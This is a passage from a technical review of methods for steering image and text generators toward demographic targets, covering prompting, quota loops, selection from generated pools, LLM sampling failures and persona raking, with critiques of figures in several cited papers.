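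Headshots are among the easiest images in which to follow a demographic instruction. In busier scenes, whether a model complies depends heavily on what it would have drawn without the instruction. *IMPLICIT-Bench* pairs each neutral prompt with one version that requests the stereotype and one that requests its opposite. Across all the scenes, Qwen-Image followed 72% of the requests for the stereotype and 48% of the requests for its opposite.

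The gap was widest in scenes with the strongest default, where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype. In those scenes, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests against it 54%. The model drew the stereotype anyway in 31% of the pictures where the request went against it. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture sampled.

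If a user tosses a fair coin to choose between the two requests in such a scene, the stereotype appears in about 64% of the pictures (½ × 97% + ½ × 31%) and its opposite in about 27%, with neither visible in the rest. This is more balanced than the default but far from an even split. The benchmark is deliberately hard, since it contains only scenes with a stereotyped default, and some of its contrasts, such as intimidating versus kind, aren't demographic. Its rates therefore shouldn't be read as typical. The same pattern appeared on Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used to choose the scenes. On that model, the gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero where the default was weakest to 59 percentage points where it was strongest.

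### A target supplied by a language model

Nizam and Davis add a step before the prompts, in which GPT-4o proposes the target. The user chooses a scope, such as the United States or the whole world. GPT-4o returns a list of groups with their shares, a confidence score and its sources, and the system logs all of it. In their example for a doctor, the shares are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. If the confidence is low, or if no meaningful statistics exist, as for "a happy person", the system uses equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from pale to dark. The log makes the choice of target visible, but Nizam and Davis acknowledge that GPT-4o's figures can be wrong.

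They used 36 prompts for headshots of people in 30 occupations (ten each of high, moderate and low status) and six other situations, such as "someone smiling" or "a person suspected of a crime". They generated 50 pictures per prompt for each setting. The main generator was Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion, and they repeated the occupational test with SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2.

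Without steering, people pictured in high-status jobs tended to have lighter skin than those in low-status jobs. In the high-status jobs, 69% had the second-lightest skin type and fewer than 2% had either of the two darkest. In the low-status jobs, over 48% had one of the two darkest types and 24% had one of the two lightest. Steering towards equal shares for every group that GPT-4o listed reduced the second-lightest type from 69% to 27% of the high-status pictures and raised the two darkest types to 30%. In low-status jobs, the darkest type fell from 34% to 18%.

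To measure the change, they grouped the skin tones into light, medium and dark and computed the Alignment Error (the sum of squared differences) from a third each:

| Generator | High status | Moderate status | Low status | Average | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.179 → 0.023 | 0.122 → 0.027 | 0.087 → 0.039 | 0.129 → 0.030 | 77% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.313 → 0.012 | 0.110 → 0.020 | 0.019 → 0.007 | 0.147 → 0.013 | 91% |
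| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.056 → 0.014 | 0.041 → 0.020 | 0.020 → 0.003 | 0.039 → 0.012 | 69% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.037 → 0.017 | 0.027 → 0.003 | 0.024 → 0.0002 | 0.029 → 0.007 | 77% |

The error fell in all twelve cases, which is good evidence that the method makes skin tones more even. However, some of the printed reductions don't match the errors printed beside them. For DALL·E 2, the paper gives reductions of 80.3%, 64.2% and 82.1% for high-, moderate- and low-status jobs, but the reductions calculated from the errors are 54.7%, 89.1% and 99.2%. Only the printed average reduction, 77.3%, matches the errors. The paper therefore overstates the improvement in high-status jobs, where DALL·E 2 was initially most skewed.

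The starting error for Realistic Vision also doesn't match the reported skin types. If 69% of the high-status pictures fall into one light skin type and fewer than 2% are dark, the error must be at least 0.227, but the table gives 0.179. A higher starting error would make the improvement larger, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the result, though it does make the exact percentages less reliable.

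A more basic problem is that even a perfect match to a racial target can score badly on skin tone. If GPT-4o lists four groups, the generator follows every prompt perfectly, and two groups come out with light skin, one with medium and one with dark, the skin tones are 50% light, 25% medium and 25% dark, for an error of 0.042. That is worse than the average result for any of the four generators. The error also depends on how many groups GPT-4o lists. Nizam and Davis reserve the Alignment Error for targets defined by skin tone, yet their main table applies it to occupations.

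The fallback avoids this problem because it defines the target in skin types from the start. For the two prompts about crime, where Realistic Vision tended to draw darker skin, each of the six types came within two percentage points of the 16.7% target. For "someone smiling", where over 80% of the original pictures showed one of the two lightest types, the final mix was also nearly even.

Uneven targets also shifted the images as expected. With a target halfway between GPT-4o's statistics and equal shares, 48% of the people shown in high-status jobs had light skin, 26% medium and 26% dark. A target of 80% Black people produced the darkest skin type in 43 of 50 pictures. Nizam and Davis didn't test a target that matched GPT-4o's statistics exactly.

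### Why words for dark skin had more effect

On Realistic Vision, Nizam and Davis also compared their method with three others. The average error was 0.129 without steering, 0.030 with their method and 0.086 with Fair Diffusion, which intervenes in the sampling process. ITI-GEN, which learns prompt tokens from photographs, raised the error to 0.335. The approach of Bansal and colleagues raised it to 0.378 and produced dark skin in 78% of the high-status pictures, 77% of the moderate-status ones and 93% of the low-status ones.

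Nizam and Davis attribute this to the captions in the training data. People captioning a photograph of a doctor rarely mention light skin, because they take it for granted, but they are more likely to mention dark skin. The model therefore links words for dark skin strongly to a person's appearance, and words for light skin only weakly.

Suppose "dark skin" in a prompt always works, "light skin" changes nothing, and a user picks between them with equal probability for each image. For a job where the model shows dark skin 10% of the time without steering, the result is 55% dark (½ × 100% + ½ × 10%), close to the intended 50%. For a job where it does so 70% of the time, the result is 85%, which is further from 50% than without steering. This may be why the paper's own method left the largest error on Realistic Vision in low-status jobs.

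The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly. Bansal and colleagues' sentences typically mention skin colour without specifying dark or light, so the phrase "skin color" itself would have to steer the model towards dark skin. ITI-GEN's tokens aren't words. A direct test would vary only the word for skin tone and count the results. *DebiasPI* offers some support from a different generator. Even with a target strongly skewed towards light skin, DALL·E 3 never produced any of the four palest shades on the ten-shade Monk scale, though that experiment had only 50 pictures.

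The asymmetry also shows that a prompt can sometimes override a strong default. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, requests against the default failed most often, whereas words for dark skin worked even for jobs that the model associated with light skin. A user can't predict whether a new prompt will override the default.

### Loops that respond to the pictures

*DebiasPI* corrects the demographic mix as images are generated, using only prompts and outputs. The user sets a quota for each group, such as 25 men and 25 women. Once the running count reaches a group's quota, the method prompts the model to stop choosing that group.

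With the count, the generator produced five or six people from each of nine racial groups in runs of 50 pictures. Without it, the generator had produced ten Black people and one Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. A request for 90% women gave 45 women and five men, and a separate classifier confirmed the result.

A request for 90% White people produced 40 out of 50 (80%), although the paper describes the target as met exactly. The program interpreted the request as also requiring at least one person from each of the eight other groups, which is impossible in 50 pictures if 45 show White people.

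The loop controls the totals but leaves the order to the model. The groups the model tends to produce least often therefore pile up at the end, when no other quota remains. Someone who stops after 20 of the 50 pictures may get a skewed set. *DebiasPI* suggests splitting the run into smaller groups, each with its own quotas, which limits the problem. A user who shuffled a list of 25 men and 25 women beforehand, and named the next one in each prompt, would get the same totals without the skewed start. The loop's advantage over such a list is that, with an outside classifier, it detects when a prompt fails and keeps the place open.

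*Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses feedback to adjust the strength of the steering after each batch. Each group's weight starts at zero. The program generates 100 pictures, and CLIP labels the faces. A group's weight then rises in proportion to its excess over an equal share, or falls if the group is below that share. During the next batch, the weights push the pictures away from the overrepresented groups.

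For a prompt about a person, men made up 74% of the first batch, 48% of the second and 49% of the third. For the six skin types, the KL divergence from equal shares fell from 0.238 to 0.007 and then 0.003 nats. Occupations were harder:

| Occupation | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 64% |
| Professor | 100% | 57% |
| Politician | 90% | 65% |
| Cashier | 33% | 49% |
| Teacher | 20% | 45% |
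| Housekeeper | 2% | 46% |

The final divergence for skin types, 0.003 nats, is suspiciously low. If a perfectly even generator produced 100 independent pictures, chance would leave a divergence of about 0.025 nats on average, and a value as low as 0.003 would occur less than one time in fifty. The published before-and-after pictures have nearly the same composition, which suggests that every batch started from the same random noise. If so, the weights may fit those 100 pictures better than new ones, which could be tested only on a batch generated from new noise.

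The method needs control of the sampling process because the weights act inside the denoising steps, although He and colleagues describe the generator as a black box. It also has to start again for every new prompt, which takes about 5 to 20 minutes on a powerful graphics card.

A user with black-box access can still use the feedback rule by applying it to the coin. If "a female doctor" fails one time in ten, so that a fair coin produces only 45% women, the user adds the missing five points to the coin's probability of landing on "woman". At 55%, the coin produces 49.5% women, and another half point raises that to 49.95%. The user doesn't have to work out the compliance rates, but each round needs enough pictures to measure the gap. With 100 pictures, the standard error is about five percentage points, as large as the error that the first adjustment is meant to remove.

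## Experiments that select from a pool of generated images

Adjusting the coin requires a new batch of images in every round. Selection uses images as they arrive, including those that don't match their prompt. Jiang and colleagues measured how many calls selection requires with real image models.

### A fixed pool of 1,000 pictures

For each model and type of prompt, the experiments simulate a user who wants 50 pictures, using a pool of 1,000 labelled by GPT-5.5. Each simulated call draws a random picture from the pool and puts it back, and the selection method determines when to stop and which pictures to return. Repeating the simulation many times gives the average number of calls and the mismatch with the target.

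Reusing a pool saves money, because one batch can take hundreds of calls and estimating a mismatch takes many batches. It also makes comparisons between selection methods fair, since all are tested on the same pictures and labels.

The simulation's weakness is that it treats the pool's shares as the model's true source rates. A group missing from the pool can never appear, and chance imbalances look like faults of the model. If a user draws one of 16 equally likely groups for each of 1,000 prompts, and every prompt succeeds, the pool's mix will still differ from an even one by about 0.0075 nats per picture on average. A fixed pool also can't test one of RDC's main advantages, that it stays exact when the provider changes the model.

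### Headshots

For the headshots of medical workers, with their 16 equally likely combinations of gender, age and race, Jiang and colleagues selected from the pictures generated with attribute-specific prompts.

With a cap of 500 calls per batch, or ten per picture, selection brought the KL mismatch below 0.00015 nats per picture for all three generators. Selection took an average of 5.1 calls per returned picture for Flux and about 3.1 for Qwen and HiDream, well below the cap, because a run ends once its list is full. Stopping when the mismatch reached a chosen level gave nearly the same results, and the pattern was similar for batches of 25 and 100.

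The theory predicts a mismatch near zero for any source that produces every group often enough, so the number of calls is more informative. Flux needs more calls because few of its pictures get the label Hispanic or Latino. For Qwen and HiDream, failed prompts account for few of the calls. Even if every prompt succeeded, filling lists of 50 random draws would take about 2.7 calls per picture, because a list might include seven young Asian men and no old White women, and the calls continue until the seventh young Asian man appears.

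### Photographs of three people

Jiang and colleagues also requested candid photographs of three adults in a medical setting. The target gave equal shares to eight compositions, which combine three choices:

- two women and one man, or one woman and two men;
- one White person, one Black person, and either one Asian or one Hispanic person;
- three young adults, or two young adults and one older one.

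The prompts gave these totals but didn't specify, for example, which of the three people should be older. GPT-5.5 counted the people in the foreground and labelled each one. A photograph with four people or two White people matched none of the eight compositions, so it was unusable.

These were the results for HiDream:

| Prompt | Usable photographs | Showed the requested composition | Compositions seen |
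|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling instruction | 2.8% | – | 6 of 8 |
| Attribute-specific | 62.4% | 21.9% | 8 of 8 |

With attribute-specific prompts, 40.5% of the photographs did not match their own prompt but showed one of the other seven compositions. These made up about two thirds of the usable photographs. For example, a prompt might ask for three young adults and produce a photograph that is correct except that one of them is older. The target also includes that composition, so the photograph is still usable. RDC uses only the labels, so it can select such photographs without any change to the method.

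With a cap of 1,000 calls per batch of 50, selection reduced the mismatch to 0.00036 nats and took an average of 11.9 calls per photograph. It would have taken only about three if the usable photographs had been spread evenly over the eight compositions, so most of the calls were made while waiting for rare compositions.

With a cap of 100 calls, 0.4% of runs produce too few usable photographs to fill a batch, and with a cap of 200 almost none do. But even a full batch may lack the rarest compositions.

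Qwen's shortage was much worse, because one composition appeared only once in its 1,000 photographs. To trace how the mismatch falls, Jiang and colleagues had to raise Qwen's cap to about 156 calls per returned photograph, compared with 20 for HiDream.

The fixed pool is least reliable in this case. One appearance in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, so an exact match could take from about 22 to 5,000 calls per photograph. Because the pool contains only one such photograph, a simulated batch that matches the target contains about six copies of it. The repetition doesn't affect the mismatch, which depends only on the labels.

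A user could drop the composition and accept a mismatch of at least 0.13 nats per photograph. Trying another prompt first would probably be better, such as one that describes each of the three people separately.

### A face-recognition audit

A face-verification program turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and reports a match if two embeddings are similar enough. An auditor may want to know the program's false-match rate, the share of pairs of different people that it reports as matches. False matches are more common between people who look alike, so the rate depends on how many of the pairs are two people from the same demographic group.

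Jiang and colleagues used their generated headshots as test faces. They assumed that every picture showed a different person, so they counted every match as false. They drew ten sets of 200 pictures from each generator's pool and selected 50 from each set twice, once using RDC with a cap and once using proportion matching, which comes as close to exact quotas as the pictures allow.

Fifty pictures form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. With 16 groups, exact quotas mean three pictures from each of 14 groups and four from each of the other two. Three pictures form three pairs and four pictures form six, so the number of same-group pairs is

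14 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 54.

If each picture's group is instead drawn independently from the target, any two pictures share a group with probability 1/16, which gives about 77 such pairs on average. Each group's average share is the same in both cases, but independent draws sometimes produce six or seven pictures of one group, and six pictures form 15 pairs.

For HiDream, the program matched 94.7% of same-group pairs and 0.52% of the others. The false-match rate for independent draws from the target is therefore

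1/16 × 94.7% + 15/16 × 0.52% = 6.40%.

With exact quotas, only 54/1,225 = 4.4% of the pairs share a group, and the rate falls to 4.67%. RDC with a cap of 200 calls produced 72.6 same-group pairs on average and a rate of 6.10%. The other generators showed the same pattern:

| Generator | Same-group pairs matched | Other pairs matched | False-match rate, ideal | RDC with a cap | Exact quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
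| Flux | 3.7% | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% | 0.21% |
| Qwen | 83.0% | 0.45% | 5.61% | 5.30% | 4.09% |
| HiDream | 94.7% | 0.52% | 6.40% | 6.10% | 4.67% |

Exact quotas lower the estimate by about a quarter in each case. RDC with a cap also gives a slightly low estimate, probably because lists with many pictures from one group are the hardest to fill. With only ten batches, chance may have contributed too.

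The example shows that the right average shares can still give the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues estimated the two match rates once from each whole pool and kept them fixed, so the methods differed only in the number of same-group pairs. An easier way to avoid the problem, for an auditor who knows the groups, is to use the same two rates and give same-group pairs a weight of 1/16, which produces 6.40% however the batch was selected. This is also more precise than relying on a single random batch, where the number of same-group pairs typically varies by eight or nine and moves the HiDream estimate by about 0.65 percentage points.

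The joint distribution matters more when someone will analyse the pictures as an ordinary sample, without using the group labels. Even then, the error from exact quotas shrinks as the batch grows. With 800 pictures, 50 from each of 16 groups, 6.13% of pairs of pictures share a group, compared with 6.25% for independent draws.

The HiDream figures also depend heavily on treating every picture as a different person. If a program matches 94.7% of same-group pairs, the generator is probably producing nearly the same face repeatedly. The 6.40% may therefore be due more to the generator's lack of variety, which selection can't fix, than to the program's errors with real people.

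### Related tests

Flux, Qwen and HiDream have downloadable weights, although Jiang and colleagues called them through a hosting service. Nobody appears to have published a test of selection alone on a closed image model. The closest work checks the outputs and then changes the prompts.

*A Black-Box Technique to Mitigate Gender Bias for Generative AI* (Cohen and Saabni, 2025) describes a method that detects the faces in generated pictures, classifies their gender and alters the prompts to reduce the imbalance. *Equality AI*, a student project by Rubin, Ofenstein and Eliyahu that Cohen supervised, takes a similar approach. When the students asked Stable Diffusion for a firefighter, all four pictures showed men, and they got women only by naming the gender. Their system uses the classifier DeepFace and treats a set as biased if more than half of the pictures show one gender. This test is too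 strict for small sets, because a perfectly fair generator would fail it 62.5% of the time with four pictures and every time with five.

*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user decide the mix. The tool labels a set of generated pictures and shows their mix as a bar chart. The user drags the bars to the wanted proportions, and the tool draws attributes at random in those proportions, adds them to the prompt and generates a new set. In a study with 20 participants, it was more effective than ordinary prompting and two automatic methods. The tool replaces the whole set each time, so it discards pictures that already fitted the target.

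Selection predates the current versions of these generators and has other uses. Kong, Yuan and colleagues applied it to image search, where a neutral query should return equal numbers from each group. Their method adjusts the results after the search. Earlier methods tried to remove gender and race from the model's internal representations, but the results stayed skewed because the collection was skewed. A collection may also have too few images of women doctors to balance the results, whereas a generator can make more.

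Other researchers select pictures to build training data. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) edits photographs so that the person appears to belong to a different group. It makes several versions and keeps the one that best matches the prompt and preserves the original objects and colours. It checks colour because generators tend to dress women in brighter clothes, a stereotype that RDC would keep.

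*PopAlign* (2024) suggests replacing randomly chosen pictures one at a time and keeping each change only if it brings the set closer to the target. A person can judge the changes, which helps with attributes that a classifier handles badly. But if the procedure runs until no change helps, it ends at exact quotas, with the same shortage of same-group pairs as in the audit. It also wastes calls. With a model that generates 80% men and 20% women, starting from 40 men and 10 women and reaching an even set of 50 would take about 165 calls in total. Keeping every picture and stopping at the 25th woman would take about 125.

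### When selection is worth the calls

Jiang and colleagues note that selection can't improve on attribute-specific prompts that never fail. Real prompts sometimes fail, so the user has to weigh the remaining mismatch against the effort of removing it.

For the headshots, we can estimate both from the main error, in which GPT-5.5 labels pictures from prompts for Hispanic or Latino people as Asian. The table assumes that a quarter of the prompts name each racial group and that all other prompts succeed:

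| Generator | Total variation distance without selection | Calls per picture with selection | Calls per picture with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream | 3% | 3.1 | 1.04 |
| Qwen | 6% | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Flux | 12% | 5.1 | 1.22 |

For HiDream, selection triples the number of calls and corrects about three images in a hundred. A publisher would probably not find this worthwhile, especially since some of those three may be labelling errors. For Flux, the mismatch is large enough to matter for most purposes.

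The last column shows a method that Jiang and colleagues didn't test. The user draws a group from the target, names it in the prompt and repeats that prompt until the image's label matches. This matches the target exactly for the same reason as RDC, as far as the labels are correct. It takes fewer calls because each request is for a group that is still missing, whereas the pool contains pictures of all 16 groups in random order.

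Retries would also help with the photographs of three people. At a compliance rate of 21.9%, they would take an average of 4.6 calls per photograph, and more if some compositions fail more often than others. To save calls, the user could use each photograph that missed its prompt to fill another open place on the list. This combines the main advantage of selection with prompts for the compositions still missing.

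Retrying fails if a prompt never produces the composition it names, but selecting from a pool of images from several prompts can still work if another prompt happens to produce that composition. Selection is also better when the user wants to keep the neutral prompt, as long as that prompt produces every wanted group. With HiDream, the neutral prompt did not produce every wanted group.

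## Experiments with generated text

Unlike a picture of a doctor, a paragraph about one can leave out gender, race and age. The right annotator for an attribute depends on how the text conveys it.

Text is easiest to label when it states the attribute in a fixed field. If every profile has a line for sex, a short program can read that line without error, although the rest of the profile may contradict it. Pronouns are harder to use. In "Dr Reyes finished her rounds", "her" gives the gender, but in a story with a doctor and a nurse, the annotator has to work out whom each pronoun refers to. A name like "Reyes" suggests Hispanic ancestry but doesn't establish it, so an annotator that relies on names makes the same kind of labelling errors as an image classifier. Texts with none of these clues belong in the "other" category.

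Fields also make prompting easier, because the user can draw a value and tell the model to copy it.

### Patients from four kinds of area

Jiang and colleagues tested selection on text from GPT-5.5, which created fictional patients for evaluating digital health assistants. A program set each patient's age band and care setting, and GPT-5.5 had to copy them. The model chose the city and ZIP code itself and wrote the patient's message.

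The attribute was the social vulnerability of the ZIP code. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranks areas by this, using an index that combines poverty, household characteristics, minority status, housing and transport. Jiang and colleagues divided the ranking into quartiles and aimed for an equal share of each. Their annotator looked up each ZIP code in the CDC's 2022 file instead of guessing.

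The label describes the area where a patient lives. Algodones, New Mexico, ranks above 89% of areas for vulnerability, but a particular patient there may be well off. The ranking also gives small rural and large urban ZIP areas equal weight, so a quarter of the areas isn't a quarter of the population.

The experiment compared two prompts, with 1,000 patients each. For one, the program drew a quartile at random and asked for a ZIP code in that range of the index. For the other, it drew a county and asked for a patient in or near it, without mentioning vulnerability.

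Requests that named a quartile succeeded only 35.6% of the time. Of the 644 misses, 99.5% were too high, mostly by one quartile. A request for the highest quartile can't produce a result that is too high, so nearly all of those requests, roughly 250, must have succeeded. Requests for the other three quartiles therefore succeeded only about one time in seven.

The county prompt produced a more even mix, and selecting batches of 50 patients took far fewer calls:

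| | Quartile named | County named |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code found in the CDC file | 100% | 98% |
| Calls per patient, exact selection | 21.4 | 1.7 |
| Areas with high housing-cost burden, before selection | 60% | 32% |
| The same, after selection | 35–41% | 27–30% |
| Patients in the five commonest cities, before selection | 39% | 16% |
| The same, after selection | 37–42% | 15–16% |

The ranges cover exact selection with RDC and the two versions that stop early. The 21.4 calls imply that only about 12 of the 1,000 patients from the first prompt lived in the lowest quartile. Most of the 1.7 calls with the county prompt would be needed even with a perfectly balanced source, which would take about 1.4 to fill a randomly drawn list.

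The difference is just as large if a small mismatch is acceptable. Reducing the divergence to about 0.05 nats per patient took about 12 calls per patient with the first prompt and 1.02 with the county prompt.

"High housing-cost burden" means that the area ranks in the top quarter of the country on that measure. Selection lowered the share of patients in such areas because housing costs are linked to the vulnerability index. If the patients' areas were typical of their quartiles, an even mix would put this share at about 25%, since each quartile contains a quarter of the country's ZIP areas. The county prompt came close to this after selection. With the other prompt, the mix of quartiles was even, but the areas within them were still unusually expensive.

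Selection hardly changed the concentration of cities. In a set of 50 patients, the five most common cities would account for 10% even if every patient came from a different city, so 16% is fairly varied. At the first prompt's 39%, about 20 of the 50 patients came from five cities. The county prompt did better because it led the model to choose more places.

A more direct approach would be to draw a ZIP code from the CDC file and put it in the prompt. GPT-5.5 would only have to copy it, and the quartiles would match the target without any selection. This works because the annotator is a table, which the user can also use to find ZIP codes in a given quartile. Selection is more useful for attributes that the user can recognise in a finished text but can't easily specify beforehand.

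### Asking a language model to make the draw

Both prompts relied on a random draw outside the model. A sampling instruction would have the model make the draw, an approach that worked badly for images of medical workers. A language model seems better suited to this because it already picks each word at random, weighted by probability. If it gave "man" and "woman" a probability of one half each, repeated calls would produce an even mix.

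Models trained to follow instructions tend to put nearly all the probability on one option. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability of "1" was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models almost never gave an answer when its stated probability was just below 50%, and nearly always gave it when the probability was just above 50%. If gender worked the same way, a request for 45% women would produce about 2% women, much further from the target than the 80/20 split for doctors.

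In one test, five models had to assign a piece of genetic data to one of two genes in proportion to earlier counts. All five calculated that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found the same gap in GPT-4o. When asked to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, the model chose A in all 200 calls, though it gave the right shares when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, eight ways of asking for a single draw left an average total variation distance of at least 0.43 from the target, even when the prompt named the bias or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two ways of asking for the whole distribution reduced the distance to 0.03.

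Much of the problem comes from the training that teaches models to follow instructions. On a similar set of tasks, three open models had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20 before that training and 0.34 to 0.54 after it.

Users can often adjust the temperature, a number that divides the differences between the options' scores and so makes a model's choices more or less random. A 70/30 split between two options requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 after this division. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the original scores differed by 14 or more, which would require a temperature of about 17 or more, but the service allowed at most 2.

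Newer models in these tests also failed. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3.5 Flash to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, it chose one of the servers about 0.1% of the time. The order of the options can also affect which ones models favour. When asked to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up" with one ordering and "left" and "right" with another.

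There is less evidence on demographic attributes for text than for images. These tests mostly used digits, letters, coins and servers, so they show that models are generally weak at making random choices but don't measure how a model would choose between "a man" and "a woman" for a story. Jiang and colleagues tested prompts and selection on gender, race and age in images, but their text experiment used an index for areas. The finding about missing female characters in children's stories concerns what models write by default, so it is a reason to steer them but not evidence of which method works.

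### Several answers in one call

A model matches the stated probabilities better when its earlier answers are in its context. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers per call, the first still behaved like a switch, but the second tended to compensate for it. With ten answers per call, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average shares were fairly close to the stated probabilities.

The answers are then no longer independent. With a stated probability of 15%, ten independent answers should include three or more "1"s about 18% of the time. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" in nearly every set of ten, and Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of its sets. A user who generates patient profiles this way would get batches that resemble each other too closely. Exact quotas caused the same fault in the face-recognition audit.

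Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all its earlier choices, it matched an even target reasonably well but avoided repeating recent values. When it produced many values in one answer, it sometimes repeated the same sequence every ten values.

By contrast, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that larger models were surprisingly good at generating samples, in some cases matching the target more closely than a true random sampler would. That is good for getting average shares right. But samples that are consistently closer to the target than chance allows aren't independent draws, so this result is more consistent with the other experiments than it first appears.

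### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's ability to describe a distribution. The user asks for five stories with a probability for each, instead of a single story. The method needs only prompts and outputs. In creative writing, the results were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompts, by an automatic measure of how much the texts differ in meaning.

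The proposed explanation is that people who rate answers during training prefer familiar text, so the model learns to give the most typical answer. When the request is for a distribution, the most typical answer is a varied list. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states with probabilities, its probabilities were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

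Matching the training text is the wrong standard for a demographic target. If that text mentions men four times as often as women among doctors, a perfect score would require 80% men and 20% women. A user with a target already knows the probabilities and gains nothing by having the model repeat them. The method is more useful for varying the other details in the profiles, while the user draws the gender separately.

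The probabilities that a model writes down can also be wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, on distributions such as the highest roll of several dice. They measured the excess total variation distance, which is the distance beyond what a perfect random sampler would show. Verbalized sampling lowered it only from 0.589 to 0.518. The probabilities that Qwen wrote down were typically 0.71 away from the target, whereas GPT-4o's descriptions were within 0.05 on each of Jang and colleagues' tasks. The smaller model and the harder distributions probably each explain part of this difference.

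Even the gain in variety may come mostly from asking for a list rather than for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions within its first 100 responses when asked for every answer, and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

### Drawing outside the model

To remedy this, Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to turn it into a choice. To choose evenly among ten digits, a model can divide the range into ten equal parts and report which part contains the number. All versions of Qwen3 with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test on this task. Their scores were identical, probably because they all did the arithmetic correctly on the same numbers. Qwen3-32B also handled unequal shares of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%.

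Letting the model run code doesn't always make its answers random. In the same study, Gemini models wrote programs that called a standard random-number function, but each program ran in a fresh environment that apparently started from the same state, so the answer was the same every time. Telling the model to initialise the function from the current time mostly fixed the problem when the model followed the instruction, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow it.

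With attribute-specific prompting for a demographic target, the model doesn't have to sample or calculate anything, so only failures to follow the prompt can distort the mix. These failures should be rare when the prompt states the field's value, but the model can still lack the knowledge it needs. The draw for the vulnerability quartiles was perfectly random, but GPT-5.5 didn't know which ZIP codes belonged to the quartile.

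### Training a new model for the target

An earlier solution changes the model itself. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) lets the user specify a share, such as half of all generated biographies being about women. The method looks for the distribution of texts that meets this condition and is closest to the original model in KL divergence. If the categories don't overlap, this distribution multiplies the original probability of every text in category i by qᵢ/pᵢ, the same ratio as in rejection sampling. A new model is then trained to approximate this distribution. After training, each text takes one call, but the user needs access to the weights and has to train again for each new target.

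Arabi and colleagues instead train a model to follow whatever distribution the prompt states. For each prompt, the model gives 64 answers, and each answer x receives a reward of

2 × (target share of x − share of the other 63 answers that are x).

If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the 63 other answers are all A, another A scores 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6, while a B scores 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training therefore makes B more likely until the shares are close to the target.

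On types of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training, this lowered the excess distance from 0.589 to 0.376. Training on similar prompts worked much better for questions with at most six options, such as drawing a coloured ball or answering an opinion survey as someone from a given country, where it removed 80% to 92% of the excess. Choosing among demographic categories resembles this easier case. If a provider trained its model this way, sampling instructions would become more useful to its customers.

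### Personas matched to a population

Researchers who use language models to simulate surveys need personas that resemble a real population. According to *MetaPersona* (2026), most such simulators give the model demographics as input. This is attribute-specific prompting with census or survey data as the target.

The safest version samples complete demographic profiles of real people. Jang and colleagues drew respondents from Pew Research Center surveys and copied each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party into a prompt. They sampled using the survey's weights, which correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented among those who answered. Combinations of traits, such as older women with low incomes, then appear as often as the survey estimates, apart from sampling noise.

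Sometimes the user has only separate totals, such as the share of women and the share of young people. A common way to match these is raking, also called iterative proportional fitting. The user reweights the personas to get the right share of women, reweights them again to get the right share of young people, and repeats until both are right. The user can then select personas in proportion to these weights.

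Raking leaves the link between the attributes as the model made it. Take a model whose doctors have the mix of gender and age from the earlier example, and suppose that in the real population half are women, half are young, and the two are unrelated:

| | Model's output | After raking | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old men | 64% | 38% | 25% |
| Young men | 16% | 12% | 25% |
| Young women | 14% | 38% | 25% |
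| Old women | 6% | 12% | 25% |

Both totals are correct, but a quarter of the personas are in the wrong combination. This could be especially harmful in clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients for teaching or testing. A set of vignettes could match a disease's statistics for sex and for age and still make most of the women young, even if the disease usually affects women late in life.

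Published persona sets have the same problem. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), which covers adjusting personas after generation, cites an audit of Nemotron-Personas-Korea, an NVIDIA set based on Korean population statistics. The audit's title begins "Marginal alignment does not guarantee joint-distribution fidelity", meaning that a set can match the population's totals for each trait without matching how the traits combine. To correct the combinations, the user needs data on them, or at least a sample of real people from the population.

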